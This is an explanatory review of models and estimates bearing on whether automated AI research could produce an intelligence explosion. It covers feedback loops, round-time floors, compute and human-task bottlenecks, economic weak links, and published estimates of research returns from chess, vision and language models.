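Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, uses a similar story about human researchers whose minds run as software on their own company's chips to distinguish strong feedback from weak. Engineers at the chip maker Intel already used computers to design computers, and some of his readers thought this made Moore's Law a self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky's test was to imagine changing the level of the technology and ask how much the rate of progress would change in response. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old machines, a doubling would take perhaps nineteen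 months instead of eighteen. But the simulated researchers would work 64 times as fast if they had chips from six doublings ahead.

A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on ten-year-old hardware, and Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how computationally intensive Intel's work was. His figures are guesses, but his test is a sound way to examine how strongly the research rate responds to A, which is what λ measures in the equation above.

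### Loops that come in rounds

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain in an AI's ability immediately speeding up its research. Real loops run in rounds. Researchers find improvements, build them into a new system and only then benefit from them. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but a round of AI development may take months or years.

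Ord starts with continuous models. If Ȧ is proportional to a power of A, as in Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time. This result depends on the choice of a power, because accelerating growth is not always singular. If A grows at a rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards, which adds up the time taken by each small increase. Growth is singular only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A it is infinite, so A has a finite value at every date, even though its percentage growth rate rises for ever and it grows as an exponential of an exponential. This form is a narrow exception among continuous models, but it could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number because they learned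 from one another. Ord later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had preferred this form in 2003, for much the same reason.

If growth comes in rounds of equal length, it can't be singular, which would mean reaching infinity in a finite time. This is true however steeply the gains rise, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². Its successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If A instead grew continuously at a rate of A², it would reach infinity after one unit of time. With rounds that each last one unit, A has only reached 2 by then, though it grows extremely fast afterward.

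Growth can be singular only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, so the generation time, the time one full round takes, has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten times the length of the first, but it still grows without limit, so growth isn't singular. If the second round instead takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth, all the rounds together take only about 1.64 times as long as the first. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in 1999 that growth is singular if machines speed up with the square of the number of generations, but not if they speed up only in proportion to it.

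Ord states the result as a theorem, in which growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold. The "Zeno condition" is that the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum, and the "boundlessness condition" is that A eventually passes every finite level. In one of his examples, the nth round takes 1/n of the time of the first and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but the growth isn't singular because the lengths of the rounds have no finite sum. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, because A goes to infinity and all the rounds together take only about a hundred times as long as the first.

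The example also shows why doubling time is a poor guide to how long each round takes. A loop that doubles A every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If each round multiplies A by more than the last, the doubling time can fall toward zero while the rounds stay the same length.

### A floor under the round time

Nobody expects real rounds to become arbitrarily short. If every doubling in Solomonoff's series must take at least a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it and every later doubling take a month. At month 48, when the original series reaches infinity, this version has completed six doublings and its computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, which is extremely fast, about 4,000-fold a year, but still ordinary exponential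 growth.

The exponential depends on each round adding the same percentage. With a fixed round time, Jones's equation gives this result only near r = 1. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows, growth still fades, and if they get harder more slowly, it still accelerates, though not to infinity. Returns and round times therefore have to be read together:

| Gain from each round | Rounds can't get shorter than some minimum | All the rounds fit into a finite time |
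|---|---|---|
| The percentage keeps rising | Super-exponential | Singular |
| The percentage stays the same | Exponential | Singular |
| The percentage falls towards zero, but the total has no limit | Slower than exponential | Singular |
| The total has a limit | Levels off | Levels off |

The minimum time per round depends on the loop. Better chip-making equipment can take decades to develop, while training a new model from scratch takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, within seconds. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing the model will probably improve somewhat and then stall.

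Training is the most obvious candidate for a floor on how long each round takes. Forethought argues that AI companies could keep shortening it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and a factor of 10 to train a larger model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, estimates how much this would slow the acceleration. Its median assumption is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If the company also has to halve its training time, it needs a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but about 20% more slowly. In a more extreme case, where one doubling of software would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two.

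The note also contains a simulation in which retraining matters much more. If AI takes over all research when a training run still lasts 100 days, software goes to infinity in about 16 months in one typical case, compared with 5 months if no retraining were needed. The results differ because in the first calculation companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when the explosion begins. In the simulation, automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. If runs last 30 days at the start, retraining makes the process take about twice as long, rather than about three times as long.

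Even with retraining, the simulated software level goes to infinity, because the model lets training improve continuously and sets no minimum length for a run. The note doesn't treat the infinity as realistic either, and uses it to mark the point where some other limit takes over. Forethought and Ord disagree about how far round times can fall. Forethought assumes that a company can keep shortening training by spreading it over enough chips at once, and says that retraining would slow progress much more if it can't. Ord thinks each kind of loop probably has a minimum round time that greater efficiency can't reduce. Neither offers measurements, and the answer could differ between kinds of training.

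### Four phases

If round times do reach a floor, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. AI does all the work and the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
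4. AI approaches some ceiling and growth levels off.

The ceiling might be the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data can achieve, rather than the highest intelligence that physics allows. An explosion could then end well short of the near-perfect reasoner that people often imagine it producing.

In the second phase, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date might fit the data very well, but extending it would predict an event that was never going to happen. Ord adds that the growth rate climbs more slowly towards the end of this phase, so a good fit would hold for only part of it. The third phase requires each round to keep adding a constant percentage, which he finds plausible but doesn't derive from anything about AI research.

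### What measured returns can't settle

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and better data would not fully settle whether the loop will explode. Ord warns that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the shape of the curve beyond that range. Two loops could match exactly through a thousandfold improvement and then diverge if ideas suddenly became much harder to find in one of them. Forethought also expects r to change. With fixed hardware, r must eventually fall to zero at the physical limits, so any explosion lasts only until r drops below 1, and nobody knows how far away that point is.

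A measure of AI ability can have a rising growth rate without ever reaching infinity. If it grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a year of that pattern would multiply it by about 310. Many readers of the economic models would conclude that it was heading for infinity, but the growth rate rises by only 10 percentage points a month, and the measure stays finite in every later month.

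Near the threshold, small differences in returns can change the outcome but are very hard to detect. With λ = 1, an r of 1.05 makes each doubling about 3% shorter than the last, and an r of 0.95 makes it about 4% longer. The first loop goes to infinity while the second slows down, but telling them apart would take many doublings of clean data, and existing measures of AI progress are noisy. Ord would still count a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how returns have been changing and how far the generation time can fall. Companies know how long their rounds take, and he suggests requiring them to report it.

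### Must a loop flatline or blow up?

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that when a process that is good at improving other processes works on itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an explosive rise. According to a summary of the post, the chance of anything resembling human-scale progress is "unbelievably low".

Yudkowsky started with a curve, y = F(t), that shows how technology improves over time with human researchers. He closed the loop by making the rate of improvement depend on the level already reached, so that dy/dt = F(y). If F is a straight line, y then grows exponentially, and if F is exponential, as with Moore's Law, y reaches infinity in a finite time. He thought human progress was already accelerating while brains stayed the same, so closing the loop had to produce faster-than-exponential growth.

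That step needs a curve for a fixed amount of research effort, and the historical record doesn't contain one. Chips improved exponentially while the industry spent more and more on improving them. A few days later, Yudkowsky himself raised the possibility that rapidly growing investment with diminishing returns fits the record of Moore's Law just as well. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, a fixed team's progress follows t^(1/β). That curve bends upwards if β is below 1 and flattens if β is above 1, so folding it in on itself gives an explosion in exactly the cases where r is above 1. The folding argument therefore restates the r > 1 condition and can't replace a measurement of r.

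The loop can also produce outcomes between a flat line and an explosion. Applying the recipe to a curve that flattens, such as the square root of t, gives quadratic growth, which continues indefinitely without exploding. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson objected that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate, and Yudkowsky accepted that a folded curve "doesn't necessarily hockey-stick". *Why AI may not foom*, a later post on the same dispute, suggests one way growth might continue without accelerating, in which an AI that has run out of insights falls back on slower, more exhaustive search.

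Yudkowsky was right that perfectly steady exponential growth is a narrow target in the continuous model, since it needs r to be exactly 1. But a much wider range of r produces growth that looks steady for a long time. With λ = 1 and r anywhere between 0.9 and 1.125, the tenth doubling takes between half and twice as long as the first, and by then efficiency has risen a thousandfold. People could also keep progress close to exponential. Forethought imagines governments slowing AI research when it seems too fast and relaxing the rules when it seems too slow, as many did with COVID restrictions. Yudkowsky allowed that a single AI might do something similar by moving its effort to wherever returns were highest, which could make growth look exponential over short periods.

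A minimum time per round rules out the blow-up, which further widens the middle ground between flat and singular growth. His practical conclusion holds up better than the mathematics, because a loop that settles into doubling every month falls in that middle ground but is still clearly faster than human progress.

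## Models of the bottlenecks: computing power and work AI cannot yet do

The condition r > 1 comes from models in which AI labour is the only research input that matters. Real AI research also needs chips to run experiments, and people still do some of the work. If AI labour grew a thousandfold while the chips and the people stayed the same, research might speed up far less than a thousandfold. The speed-up would depend mainly on how well extra AI labour could substitute for chips and human work.

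### How a scarce input sets a ceiling

Economists usually describe this problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With two inputs of equal weight, it is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, C is the compute available for experiments and L is AI labour, and all three start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) controls how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 the formula is a simple average, so enough labour could replace all the compute. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, research speed comes to depend only on the scarcer input, much as extra bakers can't make more bread from the same flour. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A ρ of 0 corresponds to a σ of 1, and a negative ρ to a σ below 1.

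If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, Y therefore cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 for ρ = −0.2 and about 5.7 for ρ = −0.4. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes Y = √(C × L). Research speed then has no ceiling, but with compute fixed, a hundred times as much labour makes research only ten times as fast.

| AI labour | Research speed at ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
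|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, and it also depends on the equal weights, which were assumed only for convenience. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accordingly had a weight of two thirds, the ceilings would drop from 32 to 7.6 and from 5.7 to 2.8.

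A self-improvement loop would stop accelerating well before research reached its ceiling. At the start, 1% more AI labour speeds up research by 0.5%, a ratio of 0.5. With ρ = −0.2, the ratio falls to 0.2 once labour has grown a thousandfold. If r measures the returns to labour and compute together, the loop accelerates only while r times this ratio is above 1. Even with a generous r of 3, acceleration would end once AI labour had grown 32-fold at ρ = −0.2, or 5.7-fold at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = 0 the ratio stays at 0.5, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 2.

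### The compute objection

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, starts with an informal version of the objection. AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take compute. Better planning would get more out of each experiment, but past some point, adding more AIs to write code wouldn't help. Ideas also get harder to find, so later discoveries would need more experiments than earlier ones. If the number of chips stayed fixed, progress would slow down.

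Researchers at Epoch AI made the objection more precise by using estimates of ρ from elsewhere in the economy. As an example, they cited a 2014 paper by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure how they had reached that figure, but the calculation with r = 3 gives a similar one. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on research speed between roughly 2 and 100.

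His best reply is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because it lets researchers run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Doubling both inputs in the CES formula doubles research speed whatever ρ is. The ceiling then rises with efficiency, and the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1. This reply holds fully only if the same improvements reduce the compute needed for both inputs. Experiments are largely training runs, while AI researchers run on inference compute, and a new method may help one much more than the other. If the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed per AI researcher, experiments will limit the speed of research in the long run.

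A sceptic could answer that the only informative experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. If a useful test takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at once, however efficient its algorithms are. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run far fewer of these large experiments than ten years earlier, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed. This is good evidence against the strict version of the sceptic's answer, but having fewer large experiments may still have slowed progress somewhat, because growth in the number of researchers and total compute could have hidden the effect. Davidson also expects researchers to learn from smaller and smaller runs, which would help only if small-scale results hold at large scale.

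Davidson doubts that economy-wide estimates of ρ apply to AI research, partly because economists typically measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This problem is equally serious for Epoch's argument and for anyone who assumes that ρ is 0. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range, so the true bottleneck could be weaker or stronger than the formula implies.

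Estimates of ρ also depend on the length of time they cover. Those over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit their new mix of labour and machines. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could make the same adjustment in days or weeks. That may be right for work done entirely in software, but if the AIs needed experiments to find out which new methods work, the shortage of compute would limit this adjustment too. He also mentions an extreme case in which an unlimited number of AIs work through the mathematics of neural networks in their heads and need no experiments, though he accepts that this isn't feasible in practice. With a fixed stock of chips it also wouldn't help, because the AIs would use far more compute to imagine an experiment than to run it.

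The estimates also cover hiring more workers, but not workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Smarter researchers could choose better experiments, so there is reason to expect a weaker bottleneck. But even the best researchers would still need to run experiments, and eight guesses are weak evidence of the bottleneck's size.

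Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, and most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The comparison with factories is reasonable, but his numbers come from his own reasoning and conversations with researchers. The two sides disagree about the maximum speed itself, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low one.

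His last reply is that AI companies need only one low-compute way to improve AI. If large experiments become the bottleneck, companies can turn to scaffolds, small experiments or better data. Research would then move as fast as its best method allows, whereas in a CES function with negative ρ its speed depends on the scarcest input. But a low-compute method could still stop producing improvements early, as Ord expects of agents that only redesign their scaffolds.

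Davidson concludes that compute probably won't block the early stages of an explosion but could well do so after efficiency has risen by a few orders of magnitude. He thinks values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But after a thousandfold increase, research is already about three times as fast with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies directly, but their two versions of the model gave conflicting results.

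### Work that only people can do

The CES function above treats AI labour as a single quantity that can do any research task. But until AI can do every task, people may be the scarce input. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research using these quantities. Tadepalli objects that the growth equation Charles Jones published in 1995 lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

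In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, each of which AI either can or can't do. The AI's capability, α, is the share of tasks it can do, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Tadepalli measures total AI labour, X, in human-researcher equivalents. The number of chips is fixed, so X rises only with efficiency. A fixed staff of L people can do any of the tasks. The tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. The company assigns people and chips to get the most research done.

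Suppose that AI labour is unlimited but AI can do only half the tasks. Everyone then moves to the other half, so each remaining task has twice as many people on it. At σ = 0 research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, and doubling is the most it can gain. If σ is higher, a great abundance of automated work can partly make up for the scarce human work, as when a company runs so many automated tests that it needs less careful judgement about each. Together, the two effects limit research to

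L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With half the tasks automated, the limit is 2L at σ = 0 and about 6L at σ = 0.61, a value that Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI model of automation. With 90% automated, it is 10L at σ = 0 and about 370L at σ = 0.61. The limit therefore depends heavily on how many tasks remain unautomated and on σ, an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

Widening the range of tasks AI can do also has a limited effect, because research can never exceed L + X, the total of human and AI labour. If AI labour amounts to no more than the human staff, research can at most double, even if AI can do every task. Letting AI take on more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly, until people have to return to tasks that AI could already do. The next table applies the model at σ = 0.61 and gives research as a multiple of what people would do alone.

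| Tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 320 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 7,800 | 130,000 |

Large gains require both more AI labour and a larger share of tasks that AI can do. In the row for 50% of tasks, increasing AI labour from 100 times the human staff to infinity adds almost nothing, and in the column for ten times the staff, going from 90% of tasks to 99% adds nothing.

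### Why an explosion needs capability and efficiency

The same two limits determine whether the loop accelerates. As technology improves, research eventually grows at the pace of whichever limit rises more slowly. Suppose each doubling of the technology makes ideas so much harder to find that research must also double to keep the growth rate steady. Growth then accelerates only if AI labour and the ceiling set by human-only tasks both more than double with each doubling of the technology. At σ = 0.61, this ceiling doubles when the share of human-only tasks shrinks by about 24%, while at σ = 0 the share has to halve.

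Tadepalli writes each requirement as a return to research. The efficiency return is r applied to inference, so it counts doublings of AI labour, while the capability return counts doublings of the human ceiling. Both must be above 1, so a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. If only efficiency improves quickly, the work people still do becomes the bottleneck, which economists call the Baumol effect. If only capability improves quickly, the number of AI researchers doesn't grow, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short.

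In this model, the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks towards zero without reaching it, yet growth can still go to infinity at a finite date. An explosion can therefore begin before research is fully automated. But this result depends on the human-only share shrinking by a constant proportion with each doubling of the technology. If 5% of tasks always needed people, research could never exceed about 2,200 times the human rate at σ = 0.61, or 20 times at σ = 0, and growth would eventually fade. A 2,200-fold increase would still transform AI research long before growth faded.

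Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. He acknowledges that an AI industry could meet both of his requirements and still be limited by compute. He also counts exceptional skill at a task as efficiency, assuming that doing a task brilliantly is equivalent to doing it adequately at lower cost. That assumption is more plausible for debugging a program than for choosing a research direction.

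### Weak links in the wider economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because unlimited output of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others. They estimate that if software, about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by only about 2% at σ = 0.5. If cognitive work worth a third of GDP became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 18% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5. These gains are smaller than Tadepalli's formula would give because nobody in this calculation moves from the automated tasks to the others.

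They also estimate what automation has contributed in the past. Machines have improved faster than people at individual tasks, but most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, even with all the later improvements in machines. This supports the idea that growth depends on removing bottlenecks one after another. However, they measured how quickly machines took over tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the calculated gap between how fast machines and people improved in the business sector falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

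Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation speeds up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the business sector, economic growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with no acceleration. If the entire economy improves like the computer industry and every task eventually gets automated, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. The slower simulation has three versions, which differ in whether AI eventually automates everything or leaves some tasks to people forever. All three follow almost the same path for 75 years, so economic growth over the coming decades would be weak evidence of which one was true.

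The simulations apply less to AI research than to the economy. Jones and Tonetti use economy-wide returns to research, with λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is only a third. Even in their fast case, machines improve about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, while most estimates of AI efficiency progress lie between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year. Weak links could hold back the use of AI in hospitals and on building sites for decades without slowing an AI company's own research nearly as much.

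Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the economy must automate the vast majority of its weak links before growth accelerates much. He adds that the dangers may come sooner. A chain fails when any one link breaks, so somebody could do great harm with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering, for example by hacking the financial system.

### Growth spurts

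Each of these models assumes a particular formula for how people, AI and compute combine. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody knows the right formula and propose measuring the strength of the loop directly. They give each link in the loop an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities along the loop. For the main loop, they multiply the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to better algorithms. If these are 2, 0.8 and 0.8, the product is 1.28 and progress accelerates. If a shortage of experiments or human judgement cuts the response of research effort to 0.5, the product falls to 0.8 and progress stops accelerating.

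Such a measurement would show how strong the loop is at one moment, but not how long that strength would last. By a rough calculation, progress would accelerate by itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, raised research productivity by at least 15%. The researchers estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising.

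Even if the product went above 1, it might not stay there. AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The whole process then becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other stage still uses as much compute as before. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, it can become at most twice as efficient, while other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is best at finding and progress then slows until it learns to find others. They expect the fastest gains where checking results takes few resources,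 such as in making models cheaper to run, and slower gains where checking takes many, such as in designing new architectures.

Acceleration could also be narrow. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so an AI might become superhuman at improving algorithms before it was superhuman at most practical work. If AI's usefulness in the wider economy meanwhile improved at an ordinary pace, perhaps for lack of data about other kinds of work, its economic effects would not reveal that the loop was accelerating.

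This long list of possible bottlenecks doesn't show that any of them will stop the loop. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors say that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Loops through chips and revenue

Several of these bottlenecks exist only because the models hold the stock of chips fixed. Over time, the loop through revenue adds chips and data, and better AI may also help engineers design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade alone, and so would a loop through training compute and data with a strength of 0.3. If a third loop, which funds more experiments and more AI researchers, adds 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The loop through training compute and data doesn't require better algorithms.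 A single AI company that spends its growing revenue on chips can also start these loops without visibly affecting GDP.

The most detailed model of these loops, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), represents the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth accelerates if the technological and financial loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the authors' own summary, reports that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Hardware research has the larger effect because its returns have historically diminished much less than those of research in other sectors.

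According to the summary, explosive growth would require AI to automate only 13% of tasks, if the share were the same in every sector, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. But these figures assume σ = 1, so the slower growth of human work can never set a ceiling. They show how strongly the loops reinforce one another without bottlenecks, and don't predict an explosion once AI can do 13% of all work. The paper treats bottlenecks as important and finds that explosive growth remains possible with them if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's capability requirement applies the same idea to AI research alone.

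Much of the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic models comes from σ. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, Tadepalli at 0.61, and Davidson and colleagues at 1 for their 13% result. None of these values comes from observing AI research with abundant AI labour, which nobody has yet been able to do. The models also differ greatly in how quickly AI takes over new tasks, which researchers can at least track from year to year.

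Even above the threshold, an explosion could be slow. Davidson and colleagues warn that if the loops are only just strong enough, output may take many decades to go to infinity. In a simple simulation that leaves out bottlenecks, output goes to infinity within six years with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at roughly 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The likelier loops are also slower, since a company can change its software in days but needs years to build a chip factory. If a lack of compute limits the software loop, progress could slow for several years before new chips provide enough compute for it to accelerate again.

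## Statistical estimates of returns and of the need for compute

The models show what would follow from given values of r and σ, but those values have to come from data. Researchers have estimated r from the history of chess programs, image recognition and language models, and σ from the spending of four AI companies. Most central estimates of r are slightly above 1, with ranges that extend below 1. The two main estimates of σ contradict each other.

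### Dividing one growth rate by another

In Jones's equation, when a technology improves at a steady rate, its efficiency grows r times as fast as research input, so the simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and staff at the leading AI companies at 0.86. Efficiency therefore multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year, and staff by about 2.4.

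r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

On these figures, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep growth steady.

The estimate of r depends heavily on what counts as research. Tadepalli's staff figure covers OpenAI and other leading companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He also mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would give an r of about 4.4. If we count the compute companies use for experiments as well as their staff, research input grows at about 1.15 a year and r falls to 0.8. A narrow count misses some of the outside research that leading companies draw on, while a broad count includes work that contributed nothing to their progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) notes that the choice matters most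 in a new field, where narrow measures start from a low base and can grow much faster than broad ones.

Dividing the rates also assumes that the field is growing steadily. Erdil and colleagues could check this for Stockfish, a leading chess program whose developers publish unusually detailed records. They converted its Elo gains from 2013 to 2024 into computing saved, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the rates gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted Jones's full equation to 255 data points, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

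The two answers differ because Stockfish was improving faster than its research could sustain. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year supports long-run efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish's earlier gains had been easier to make, and its efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network. AI research since 2022 could be in a similar position, in which case dividing growth rates would overstate r, but nobody has a detailed enough data series for AI to check this.

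### The published values

Most other estimates of r use a method that Erdil and colleagues designed for fields with very little data. For each field, they had one average rate of efficiency progress and a count of the authors who had published on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37 with a median of 1, and used the rate of progress to narrow it. In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the same method to three areas of AI, including language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used their judgement to adjust the earlier estimate for computer vision.

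| Estimate | Year | Central r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | 255 data points from one program |
| Same, computer vision | 2024 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | One average rate, 2012–2022 |
| Same, reinforcement learning | 2024 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) | One average rate, 2015–2019 |
| Same, linear programming | 2024 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) | One average rate, 1998–2018 |
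| Same, logic solvers | 2024 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) | One average rate, 1997–2018 |
| Forethought | 2025 | none given | 1–4 | Growth rates from several kinds of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (judgement) | Vision estimate with adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | One average rate and counts of publications |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | One average rate and counts of publications |
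| Tadepalli | 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Four efficiency rates and company staff |

For comparison, estimates for the whole US economy are around 0.25 to 0.32, so software research does seem to have unusually high returns.

These ten estimates are not independent. Davidson and Houlden start from Erdil and colleagues' result for vision, and Tadepalli's efficiency rate includes the same vision data. Some of the underlying figures are also very rough. Erdil and colleagues borrowed the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law for logic solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. They based this on a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

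Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best, and regards it as weak evidence against an explosion. But chess is a narrow field, and the research input there is the number of tests, which take computing power, rather than the number of people. The threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI, whereas the vision estimates measure the efficiency of training, and the reinforcement learning estimates measure how much experience a system needs to learn by trial and error.

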